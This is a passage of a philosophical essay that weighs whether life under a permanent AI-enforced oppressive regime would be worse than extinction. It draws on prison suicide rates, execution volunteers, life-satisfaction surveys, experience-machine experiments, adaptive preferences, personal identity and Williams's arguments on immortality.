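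Mundt and colleagues found higher prison suicide rates in rich countries than in poor ones, and in countries that imprison fewer people. *Exploring reasons and motivations for suicide attempts in prison* gives a 2022 rate of 202 per 100,000 for Switzerland, against a European average of 71. Swiss prisons aren't known for poor conditions. Countries that imprison few people may imprison mostly the most troubled, and rich countries may count deaths more carefully, so the pattern doesn't show that comfort makes confinement worse. But it also doesn't support the idea that material comfort is enough to make people want to live through confinement.

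A low suicide rate is weak evidence that prisoners' lives are above the neutral level. Some prisoners are afraid of dying, some stay alive for their families or their faith, and most expect to get out. The last reason would not apply under a permanent regime. Even a low yearly suicide rate would also add up over the lifespans in Bostrom's model. After a successful launch, his model has about 0.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, slightly less than the rate of self-inflicted deaths in English and Welsh prisons. If a regime's subjects kept killing themselves at the prison rate and died of other causes at Bostrom's rate, a little over half of them would eventually die by suicide. At grade 4, where the controllers prevent suicide, the suicide rate would be zero however miserable people were.

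### Prisoners who ask for execution

American prisoners sentenced to death face something closer to the woman's choice, because they can give up their appeals and be executed sooner. Lawyers call those who do so "volunteers". The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution Volunteers* lists at least 165 between 1977 and October 2024, about a tenth of all executions in that time. The first, Gary Gilmore in Utah, was also the first person executed after the Supreme Court allowed the death penalty again in 1976. The Center's *Death sentenced prisoners volunteer for execution at ten times civilian suicide rate* reports that these prisoners volunteer at ten times the rate at which civilians kill themselves.

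Amnesty International reported in 2007 that Connecticut, Idaho, New Mexico, Oregon and Pennsylvania had executed only prisoners who volunteered. It found that most volunteers were white men and that many had a history of mental disorder, though physical illness and other factors could also contribute. On 13 August 2026 Alabama executed Jeremy Williams, who had represented himself on appeal and filed no brief. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *State of Alabama Executes Jeremy Williams*, the state's highest court approved the execution without hearing any evidence about his mental health. Both organizations campaign against the death penalty, but the link with mental illness doesn't depend on their claims, since court records describe many of these prisoners' diagnoses.

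Prisoners who volunteer for execution make up a tenth of those whom states have executed, but a much smaller share of all condemned prisoners, because most people sentenced to death since 1976 have not been executed. The rest keep going in conditions that many people would call unbearable, often in solitary cells, though they could probably hasten their deaths by asking. This suggests that the neutral level is quite low for most people, or at least that they aren't willing to act as if they were below it. But a prisoner who appeals may be holding out for release or a lesser sentence. His choice also differs from one between a long life in a cell and death, because he may be executed after a few more years anyway.

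### Afghanistan, the Gulf and East Germany

None of these groups is rich and healthy but unfree. Whole countries come closer, and the polling company Gallup asks people in most of them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. The scale doesn't refer to death, and no rung marks the neutral level.

Afghanistan had the lowest ratings in the *World Happiness Report 2025*, with a mean of about 1.4 in Gallup's figures over three years. Gallup classes people as "suffering" if they rate their lives at 4 or below now and expect to do the same in five years. By this measure, 85% of Afghans were suffering in 2018, 94% in 2021, when the Taliban took over, and 98% in 2022. Since the takeover, the Taliban have shut girls out of secondary school and women out of most jobs. But foreign aid also collapsed in 2021, and many families went hungry. Ratings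 were already terrible under the previous, freer government, during a war. We therefore can't tell from the Afghan figures how much of the misery comes from lost freedom. Comparing Afghan women with men in the same households would be more useful, since both live in the same poverty but the bans apply only to women.

The Gulf monarchies, unlike Afghanistan, are rich. In the same report, the United Arab Emirates had a mean of about 6.8 and Saudi Arabia 6.6, while the United States and Britain were both at about 6.7. Neither Gulf country lets its people vote out their rulers, and both punish blasphemy and public criticism of the authorities. Their scores are probably the best evidence from any real society that life in something like grade 2 can be well worth living, provided people are rich. Both Gulf means are above 6.05, the highest of the neutral levels that Dupret and Plant list. Afghanistan's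 mean is between the lowest of those levels, 0.56, and the 2 used in the earlier examples.

Several things limit the comparison. No AI enforces Gulf law, so people can do a good deal in private that the woman's regime would detect. Most residents of the Emirates are foreigners who went there to work and can go home, whereas she cannot leave. Citizens get generous benefits from the state. A small group whom the police treat brutally would also hardly affect the average. If 5,000 dissidents in a country of 30 million all rated their lives 0 instead of 6.6, the mean would fall by about 0.001.

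East Germans went from dictatorship to freedom without leaving home, so they would be a better test if researchers had a free survey of them from before the Wall fell. In June 1990, after free elections and before reunification that October, the German household panel first asked East Germans how satisfied they were. Satisfaction fell sharply by 1991, as factories closed, and recovered during the following decade. *Money Does Matter!* (Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields, 2004) attributed 35–40% of the rise from 1991 to 2001 to higher household incomes. The panel can therefore show how unemployment affected people who had just become free, but not how they felt while the secret police were watching them.

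East Germany's suicide rate, which its government kept secret for years, was roughly one and a half times West Germany's. The dictatorship may not have caused this difference, since the historian Udo Grashoff found that the same regions had unusually high rates long before the Communists came to power.

### Wealth against autonomy

Fischer and Boer (2011) compared the two goods more systematically in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being: Money or Autonomy?* They combined studies of anxiety, burnout and general psychological health covering 420,599 people in 63 societies, and tested whether a society's wealth or its individualism better predicted its people's well-being. Individualism here means roughly how far a culture leaves people to run their own lives. It was consistently the better predictor. Fischer and Boer suggested that wealth might improve well-being only by making people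 more independent.

If that is right, a regime that supplies wealth and withholds independence would do much less for its subjects than Bostrom's model assumes. The Gulf ratings seem to conflict with this, but they measure something different. People probably think more about income and position when they place their lives on a ladder than when someone asks how anxious they feel, so a prosperous Saudi might put herself on the seventh rung and still feel anxious.

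The result is weaker evidence about the woman than it first appears. Individualism is a cultural trait, not a measure of legal freedom, and rich societies tend to be individualist, so its effects are hard to separate from those of wealth. Comparing societies also can't show what would happen to one person if she lost her autonomy. Above all, a person can be more anxious without her life being worse than death. The study supports the claim that restriction makes life worse, which nearly everyone in this debate accepts, but it doesn't indicate how much restriction would make life no longer worth living.

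### Afraid to answer

People in dictatorships may not give honest answers. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) estimates the size of this problem in China with list experiments. In a list experiment, people see several statements and say only how many they agree with. Half of them see one extra statement, about supporting the government. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support it, and nobody has to reveal their own view. Direct questions overstated support by about 25 percentage points compared with this estimate.

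People have less reason to lie about their own satisfaction than about what they think of their rulers. Still, in a country where complaining looks like disloyalty, some will add a rung or two. If the neutral level is 5, people in Saudi Arabia would have to be overstating by 1.6 rungs on average for their true score to be neutral rather than the reported 6.6, which is conceivable. If the neutral level is 2, they would have to be overstating by 4.6 rungs, which isn't. At grade 3, nobody could trust a survey, because people would know that the controllers could read their answers.

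People may also honestly say their lives are worth living because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. Locked-in patients seem to do this, and people born under an oppressive regime might never want those things at all. Whether such contentment should count in the regime's favour is a question about welfare that surveys can't settle.

### Asking about extinction

All of this evidence compares a life with the death of one person. People may answer differently when everyone else would die too.

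Gallup came close to asking this directly in the early 1960s, when it asked Americans whether they would rather fight an all-out nuclear war or live under Communist rule. About four in five chose war, apparently agreeing with Hook. They may have been accepting only a risk of extinction, as Hook said he was, because the question didn't say that everyone would die and many people may have expected their country to survive or win. The question was also about patriotism, and answering "Communist rule" took some courage at the time.

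In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% dead to extinction. When told that humanity would have a very good future if it survived, most thought the second step was worse. How bad people consider extinction therefore depends partly on the future they expect survivors to have. A bleak, oppressive future would probably make extinction seem less bad to them, though the study did not ask about oppression.

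The time trade-off could make the personal half of the question much more precise. An interviewer could describe ten free years followed by ten years at grade 3, in good health and comfort, and ask how many of the free years someone would give up to avoid the ten at grade 3. Asking the same people separately about everyone's death would show how much of their answer concerned their own lives. They would still be imagining a life they hadn't led, like the conference-goers who imagined being locked in. It would therefore make sense to interview people who have lived under such governments and left.

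## Whether contentment produced by the regime counts as welfare

The dissident at grade 3 loses contact with her children for a decade after criticising the rulers at dinner. In one version of the case, she is furious and heartbroken, trusts nobody and guards every word. In the other, the AI alters her brain that night, and she wakes up convinced that the punishment is fair. She feels grateful to the rulers for correcting her and goes cheerfully to work. In both versions, she loses the same decade with her children and the AI keeps listening to her.

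Gratitude alone wouldn't make her happy, since a person can think a punishment just and still cry herself to sleep. The AI would also have to remove her fear and most of her grief. A mother who hardly grieves over losing her children for ten years probably loves them much less too, so the AI would have to alter her quite deeply. The regime could get similar results more slowly, through schooling from infancy or an AI companion that argues with her every evening for years.

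### What each theory implies for the teacher

A hedonist would judge the second version far better for the teacher. The resentful teacher may be below the neutral level while her grief is at its worst, and the grateful teacher may be happier than most free people are today. A hedonist can still believe the authorities wronged her, but has to count the alteration as a benefit to her.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. If only present desires count, the alteration is again a large benefit to the grateful teacher, because she wants the life she has. But the day before the alteration, she wanted to raise her children and wanted nobody to tamper with her mind. If those wishes still count, the alteration frustrates them for as long as it lasts.

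In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that someone offers to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will wake up with a very strong desire for it, which you can satisfy at once because you will always have a supply. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction would improve your life, which is hard to believe. Parfit's alternative was to count only global desires, meaning desires about how one's life, or a large part of it, should go as a whole. This avoids the conclusion that the addiction improves your life, but it still counts the teacher's obedience as good for her, because the AI has changed her global desires too and she now wants her whole life to be one of grateful obedience.

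*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists and philosophers are justified in relying on the version of preference satisfaction theory that counts only informed preferences. That restriction makes little difference here, because the grateful teacher remembers the dinner and knows why her children are gone, and learning more needn't change what she now cares about. It would matter if her contentment depended on a lie, such as a forged letter in which her children say they are happier without her.

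An objective list theorist would count the lack of freedom and family against both versions of the teacher's life. The grateful teacher has more pleasure, which is on most lists, but the resentful one still loves her children and can still see that the rulers have wronged her. Someone who gives that love and understanding enough weight could rank the miserable life above the cheerful one, though probably few people would choose the miserable life for a friend.

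The philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed an intermediate view in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He thought that welfare consists in being authentically happy with one's life, meaning that the person is informed and nobody has manipulated the values by which she judges it. On this view, the teacher's gratitude can't show that her life is going well, but it is less clear how well it is going. A welfare level of zero would make her no better off than the dead, which seems too harsh for someone who enjoys her breakfast and her work.

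### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against judging welfare only by how life feels. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would feel exactly as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers his 1989 version more effective. In that version, friendly aliens offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. People enter for life and don't remember entering.

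If only experience mattered to welfare, entering Nozick's experience machine would be the best thing a person could do for herself. Nozick expected most people to refuse. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality must be good for people in itself, since that seemed the best explanation of the refusal. Several later experiments tested whether it is the best explanation.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 (84%) chose reality over the machine. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Philosophers are no better at sticking to the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the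 philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality ignored part of the story or added something to it.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and offering to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to leave when they were told nothing about their real life, 13% when they were told it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were told it was as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, which would make people reluctant to enter the machine and also reluctant to leave it if they imagined they were already inside.

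His groups had only 24 students each, though, and the gap between the Monaco and undescribed-life groups was a single student. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) points out that his version has its own bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias both for and against the machine. His students advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and who had enjoyed the machine half much more. About 55% thought Boris should choose the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than would enter Nozick's machine themselves. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of conference slides, attributes 16 points of that difference to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality. So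 the status quo bias removed by splitting his past explains less than a third of the difference, though choosing for a stranger may remove some of that bias too.

Rowland noticed that Boris's machine life was also far more pleasant, so a person could value reality and still recommend the machine. He gave 81 people recruited online a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

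| Choice | Who answered | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Stay in, real life is in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in, real life is in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, machine more pleasant | About 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, both equally pleasant | 81 people online | 10% |
| Enter, 2019 version | 140 people online | 42% |
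| Enter, 2019 version, family and friends have already entered their own | 101 people online | 68% |

The last two rows come from Weijers's later work and suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of other people. Basil Smith had argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students might not be biased, because leaving the machine meant losing everyone they knew, and it is reasonable to want to avoid that. When Weijers told people that their family and friends had all gone into separate machines, two thirds were willing to enter one too, although they would meet only simulated copies.

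Taken together, the results suggest that most people give reality some weight, and that many would trade it for enough happiness. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard remains sceptical. He adds risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing, and points to people who find fulfilment in online worlds such as Second Life. But neither status quo bias nor risk aversion easily explains Rowland's result, where both options were new and safe.

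An economic experiment that didn't involve machines had a similar result. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, asked participants to choose for another person whose beliefs about her own situation might be false. Of the participants, 42% treated her welfare as independent of her beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on her beliefs, and 29% treated it as depending on both her beliefs and her actual situation.

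### A pill instead of a machine

The grateful teacher's classroom and colleagues are real, and she has no false beliefs about her punishment, so she isn't in an experience machine. But she has lost the ordinary emotional response to being punished.

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71% of people refused a machine like Nozick's. When they offered a pill that gives the same pleasure, which is closer to the teacher's case, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two shouldn't be compared, because the pill leaves a person's view of the world intact. The choice is then between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. This makes the pill a poor test of whether people prefer reality to pleasure, but it is still relevant to the teacher, because the regime makes that choice for her and picks pleasure.

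So roughly half the participants would accept feelings that don't fit the facts. But they were considering a pill they could refuse, and they didn't have to imagine losing their children. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that half the public would think the teacher was better off after being altered.

If a regime lied to her, her situation would be more like that of a businessman Shelly Kagan described in 1994. He dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but all of them were deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than that of a man who had the same experiences and really was loved. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have replied to such comparisons that people may be mistaking a moral difference, such as what each life contributes to the world, for a difference in welfare. That seems doubtful in the businessman's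 case, since most people feel pity for him.

The reversal experiments also make it unwise to rely on anyone's preference between the two minds. The teacher will refuse the alteration if asked beforehand, and afterwards she will refuse to have her old mind back, partly because the AI has changed her values and perhaps partly because people dislike change. So neither the gratitude of the God-Emperor's citizens nor a free person's horror at brainwashing shows whether it left the citizens better or worse off.

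### Adaptive preferences

The regime may not need to alter anyone's brain to produce contentment. After fifty years under surveillance, the resentful teacher might stop wanting to speak freely. This would be an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to restricted options. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off. Elster thought this absurd, since the fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them.

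Elster distinguished sour grapes from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic does, and from learning through experience what one likes. Sour grapes happen without the person noticing, and the preference tends to reverse once the option comes back. If the authorities switched off the cameras and the teacher soon began complaining about the rulers again, her earlier silence would have been sour grapes, whereas she might stay silent forever if the AI had altered her. Elster treated such manipulation separately, and doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects resigned. That was reasonable in 1983, but his doubt wouldn't apply to rulers whose AI could edit minds.

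The economist Amartya Sen, who was more concerned with measuring poverty, argued that people in lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so measuring their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. As evidence, he cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen saw no reason to believe that they were so much healthier than widowers.

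The widows were describing their health, and a doctor could have corrected them. It is harder to see how someone could be mistaken about being content. Sen's evidence shows that contented people may be sick or hungry, so governments shouldn't treat contentment as proof that people are healthy and well fed. It doesn't show that contentment is worth nothing to the people who feel it.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, took the argument further in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who did not think their conditions were unhealthy until a government programme told them so. They then began to demand better. She concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, and she drew up a list of central capabilities that includes health, friendship, practical reason and control over one's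 surroundings. The teacher lacks several of these in both versions of the case. But Nussbaum's list is a minimum that governments owe their citizens. A regime that fails to meet it is unjust, though people who lack several of the capabilities can still have lives well worth living.

A common reply is that discounting people's satisfaction is disrespectful to them. In *Minds of Their Own*, Uma Narayan (2002) discussed women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They complained about the heat, the discomfort and the schooling they had missed, but they also valued the modesty and community standing that the veil gave them. Narayan argued that outsiders who treat such women as dupes overlook how clearly the women understand what they gain and give up. Elizabeth Barnes raised a similar worry about disability in 2009. If non-disabled people may dismiss any satisfaction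 they wouldn't have expected to feel, then nothing a disabled person says about her life can count in its favour. Non-disabled people could then also dismiss locked-in patients who say they are happy.

This reply is persuasive when the person has reached her own view of her life, even if she has very few options. It gives good reason to believe a devout woman who says she is happy at grade 2. It doesn't help much with the altered teacher, because the rulers implanted her opinion of them. Her opinion is therefore no better evidence of how well they govern than their own would be. But she really does feel cheerful, whatever the cause, and anyone who thinks pleasure is good for people has reason to count that as part of her welfare.

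### Upbringing and manipulation

A defender of the regime could point out that nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach children to pray, to share and to love their country long before the children can weigh the arguments. If the teacher's gratitude doesn't count because someone else instilled it, it is hard to say why a free person's love of freedom should count.

Motive doesn't reliably distinguish ordinary upbringing from the regime's manipulation. Loving parents sometimes indoctrinate their children, and a regime's controllers might sincerely believe that they are saving souls. In ordinary life, a better test is whether a person would approve of how she got her values if she learned about it. For example, someone who discovers that an advertiser planted a craving may want to be rid of it. But a competent AI would also make people approve of having been altered, so more thorough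 manipulation would pass the test more easily.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele argued that a person's history matters to whether they are autonomous. He imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has worked tirelessly for years out of values she developed herself. Beth has other interests until her dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. The two women then want the same things equally strongly, but Mele thought that only Ann was autonomous in valuing her work as she does, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values.

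Mele's account fits the altered teacher, who is in Beth's position. It is less useful for children born under the regime, because babies do not yet have the ability that manipulation would bypass. For them, what happens later probably matters more. A child raised in a strict faith in a free country can meet people who think otherwise, read their books and give up the faith at twenty. At grade 3, the AI hears a child's first doubts and the authorities punish them, so she never gets to test what she learned. Upbringing at grade 3 is therefore much closer to manipulation than the same lessons would be at grade 1, even if the AI never alters a brain.

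Whether any of this lowers *welfare* is a separate question. After the brainwashing, Beth could have exactly the same thoughts and feelings as Ann. Anyone who says Beth's life goes worse from then on must believe that two people with the same inner lives, in the same circumstances, can differ in welfare because of something neither of them feels. Sumner would accept that, and so would many people who pity the deceived businessman. A hedonist would say that the dean wronged Beth without harming her.

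### Whether the altered person survives

A more radical reason not to count the altered teacher's happiness in the regime's favour is that, if the alteration is deep enough, the woman who criticised the rulers may no longer exist and the happiness may belong to somebody else. For her, the outcome would then be close to death, even though a cheerful person still lives in her body and goes to work.

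Philosophers have questioned whether a person would survive entering the experience machine. Ben Bramble suggested in 2016 that entering might kill a person, because the machine has to erase memories for the illusion to work. Christopher Belshaw had argued in 2014 that the changes would need to be drastic, since an ordinary person who suddenly found herself writing as well as Proust would think it odd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as cases of ignoring the thought experiment's rules, because Nozick's story implies that the person survives. That objection doesn't apply to a real regime, because nobody can stipulate that people would survive the changes it made to them.

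In Parfit's account of survival, direct psychological links connect a person today with a person tomorrow, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. He called two people *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many of these links between them as nearly any actual person has from one day to the next. Overlapping chains of strong connections make up psychological continuity. He argued that these relations are what matters in survival, whether or not we call the later person the same person. Since connectedness comes in degrees, survival in the sense that matters can too.

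If survival depends on how many of her psychological traits remain, the teacher easily survives. The next morning she still has nearly all her memories, her language, her skills and her taste in music. But counting traits may mislead, because it gives her love for those two children, which hardly anyone else shared, no more weight than her language, which millions of people speak.

One of Parfit's examples is close to hers. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks, and tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if his ideals change. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought the nobleman's wife could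 reasonably believe that she is still bound to the young man, and that the older man can't release her from her promise.

Some evidence suggests that people think about identity in this way. In a 2015 study of 248 relatives of patients with degenerative brain disease, the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when the disease had changed the patient's moral character. Memory loss mattered much less. An AI that rewrote the teacher's loyalties would change what people treat as most essential to who someone is. But someone who says her father isn't the same person any more usually still visits him as her father.

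The obvious objection is that people survive very large changes of belief. Hook had been a Marxist before he became one of Communism's fiercest opponents, and nobody thinks the young Hook died when his views changed. Converts often say that they used to be blind, and they are talking about themselves, not about someone who no longer exists. One could answer that Hook changed slowly and for reasons he had considered, whereas the AI changes people overnight and without reasons. But people also survive sudden religious conversions, which have no such history. Changing someone's beliefs by a bad method may wrong them, but it isn't obvious why they wouldn't survive it.

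Bernard Williams gave another reason for doubt in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first wipe your memory and give you a different character. Most people would be just as frightened. If the teacher would fear torture after such a change, she apparently expects to be the one who suffers it, and it is then hard for her to deny that she would also be the one who enjoys the contentment.

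Even if the argument from identity succeeds, it supports less than it may seem to. Let c be the share of her ordinary self-concern that the teacher has reason to keep for the altered woman, from 0 for a complete stranger to 1 for herself. If an altered year has a quality of 0.8, it is worth 0.8 × c to her. That is above zero unless c is zero, and then the regime is exactly as bad for her as extinction, and no worse. If a resentful year has a quality of 0.1, the alteration is better for her as long as c is above 1/8. If resentful years are below zero, it is better whatever c is. (These figures are invented, and they leave out any value that freedom and family have apart from how she feels.)

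She could still prefer death for reasons that the sum leaves out. The altered woman might inform on her friends or teach other people's children to inform. A person can care about not being used to serve what she hates, even if she won't be there to mind it.

The choice between a personal and an impersonal assessment matters more here than it did for resentful subjects. If the regime altered everyone so deeply that no one survived the change, a purely personal assessment would rank the result equal to extinction. An impersonal assessment would count the happy centuries in full, whoever lived them, and rank the result far above extinction, at least if this kind of contentment counts as welfare. Children born afterwards would have no earlier selves to lose, so only the older doubts would apply to them, about how they came to be content and what they were never able to want.

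## Whether endless life makes an oppressive regime better or worse

A longer life adds more years of whatever quality a regime provides, so it is the greatest benefit a tolerable regime can offer and the greatest harm an intolerable one can do. This assumes that every year is equally good or bad and that nobody leaves early. But people might tire of living even under a mild regime, and under a harsh one they might leave, if the controllers let them, or outlive the regime.

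### The Makropulos case

In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that nobody has good reason to want to live forever. He named his essay "The Makropulos Case" after a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, has stayed 42 for about three hundred years by drinking an elixir. *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (New Statesman, 2019) recounts that she has become bored, cold and indifferent, and welcomes death at the end of the play.

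Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. The desire to finish a novel is categorical, whereas someone who wants dinner usually wants it only if she will be alive to eat it. Williams thought categorical desires keep people going. He also thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were really oneself and the life made sense in light of one's present aims.

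He then posed a dilemma. If a woman's character stays much the same, only so many kinds of events can mean anything to her. In time they will all have happened, and she will end up like Makropulos. If her character keeps changing, she will always have something new to want. But the person alive in her place in the year 5000 may care about nothing that she cares about today, so she has no reason of her own to want that person's life.

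The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his paper as arguing that Williams overlooked the difference between pleasures that use themselves up and pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can do it may never want to climb it again, but she will want another good meal. Repeatable pleasures stay pleasant only if people spread them out. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) lists food, music, sex, prayer and meditation among them. It adds that people would write new novels in the time it took to read all the good ones.

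Williams also thought an endless life would need to contain something that made boredom unthinkable. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's objection that nobody asks this of an ordinary life.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a reply to the other half of the dilemma. A toddler has good reason to live to adulthood, even though she will then want things she can't yet imagine wanting. The reply is convincing for gradual change, but Williams's worry remains when the change is sudden or somebody else controls it, as with the altered teacher.

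1000-Word Philosophy also describes someone who runs a very effective malaria programme and finds life utterly tedious. She still has excellent reasons to stay alive, but they concern other people, so they don't show that her life is good for her. A regime that had ended disease would also leave fewer such reasons.

Hauskeller's *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) defends Williams and applies his argument to radically longer lives as well as endless ones. The argument therefore also covers Bostrom's model, in which people live 1,400 years on average. Makropulos tired of life much sooner than that, but she is one fictional character.

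Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, takes a position between Williams and Fischer. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row gets bored, but can enjoy it again a few months later. After a hundred viewings, she may have exhausted everything in it that interests her, and Gorman worries that the same could happen with life as a whole. The world may offer endless pursuits, but each person can take a genuine interest in only some of them, and Gorman compares these to a personal library. A painter who always wants to paint a better picture than all her previous ones might never exhaust her library. Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to be confident of being one of them.

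### Whether a strict code brings boredom sooner

Fischer's reply holds only if people have a supply of new things to do and enough control over their time to space out the old pleasures, and an oppressive regime can take away either.

A ban on gambling at grade 1 would hardly matter. At grade 2, a censor must approve new novels, and the approved ones may soon resemble one another. *Singular Immortality*, an essay that sides with Fischer, bases much of its case on a life of intellectual inquiry, which laws on speech and religion would restrict. If the authorities assign careers, a woman might still be teaching the same syllabus after 900 years. Gorman offers the plausible conjecture that getting used to a narrow set of activities could produce a kind of tunnel vision about the value of life itself.

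Suppose a woman has 100 pursuits to choose from and each would interest her for 20 years (both numbers are invented). She has enough for 2,000 years. If the regime's code bans three quarters of them, she runs out after 500. But if even one of the remaining pursuits is inexhaustible for her, she may never get bored, even under the ban.

Losing control of one's time could do more damage than losing options. At grade 4, the controllers might order a servant who loves singing to perform the same song all day for a century. The servant could still sing, but would lose the breaks that made singing a repeatable pleasure.

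Strict rules can also help people stay interested in an endless life. Prayer is on the list of repeatable pleasures, and a code with fasts and a weekly day of rest would space out other pleasures for people who lack the discipline to do so themselves. A devout woman living at grade 2 might stay interested in life longer than a free person who does whatever she likes. Even a dissident has a lasting categorical desire to outlive her rulers.

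The controllers could treat boredom by erasing people's memories. Gorman considers someone who masters chess, forgets it and takes it up again a thousand years later. If she knows she has already got everything she could from the game, starting again may seem futile. If she also forgets that anyone erased her memory, it won't seem futile, but she may lose so much of her past that it is doubtful whether she has survived as the same person.

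### Being able to leave

Boredom after five centuries matters much less if people can choose to die. A life with a quality of 0.5 per year for 500 years and −0.5 per year for the next 900 adds up to −200. If the person instead chooses to die after the first 500 years, the total is 250.

New Statesman asks readers whether they would take an elixir of endless life whose effects they could never reverse, even by suicide. That is a far worse offer than the one Makropulos had, since she could stop drinking hers. The permanence also makes the choice hard to analyse because, as Gorman points out, a 3% chance of an infinitely bad outcome is worth minus infinity and a 97% chance of an infinitely good one is worth plus infinity, so decision theory gives no straightforward answer. Being able to die removes the infinitely bad outcome, because a person can end a long life if it goes badly.

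If the subjects of an oppressive regime can choose to die, the worst case for each of them is roughly the suffering she goes through before she makes that choice. Five years at a quality of life of −1, for example, would be a loss of 5 quality-adjusted years. If she can't choose to die, her loss grows for as long as the regime keeps her alive.

Moving away is usually the better form of exit, since the person keeps her life, but it requires somewhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Emigration has also put pressure on rulers who needed workers. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because so many of its workers were leaving. Controllers whose AI does all the work would lose little if people left, so they would have less reason to build a wall, but also less reason to treat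 people well enough to keep them.

### When permission isn't enough

A regime can allow people to end their lives and still keep nearly everyone alive. The AI could alter people so that they never want to die. The grateful teacher has a legal right to end her life that she will never use, and her staying alive is no evidence that she is better off. Controllers could get a weaker effect by teaching every child that people who end their own lives go to hell.

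They could also punish the people left behind. Under a Soviet law of 1934, the adult relatives of a soldier who fled abroad could face exile even if they knew nothing of his plans. A mother at grade 3 who expected the authorities to punish her children for her death might endure centuries below the neutral level. She might do so even without a threat, because she couldn't bear to leave them.

Fear of death would keep others alive, as it probably does in prisons now. Anyone who has to ask the controllers for permission to die also reveals that she is unhappy, which may be an offence at grade 3.

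Even controllers who aren't cruel could make it impossible for people to end their lives. Governments today try to prevent suicide, and doctors can detain people who are likely to attempt it. An AI instructed to keep everyone safe could prevent every suicide. There are good reasons for some delay, since a woman who died during one bad decade might lose a thousand good years. A waiting period of a year or two would prevent many such mistakes and be a much smaller burden than a permanent ban.

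Digital people, whose minds run on computers, would be especially unable to count on escaping an oppressive regime by dying. Even if one of them shut herself down, anyone who held a stored copy of her could start her again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the option to be turned off among the legal rights that digital people might need.

### How AI could keep a regime in place

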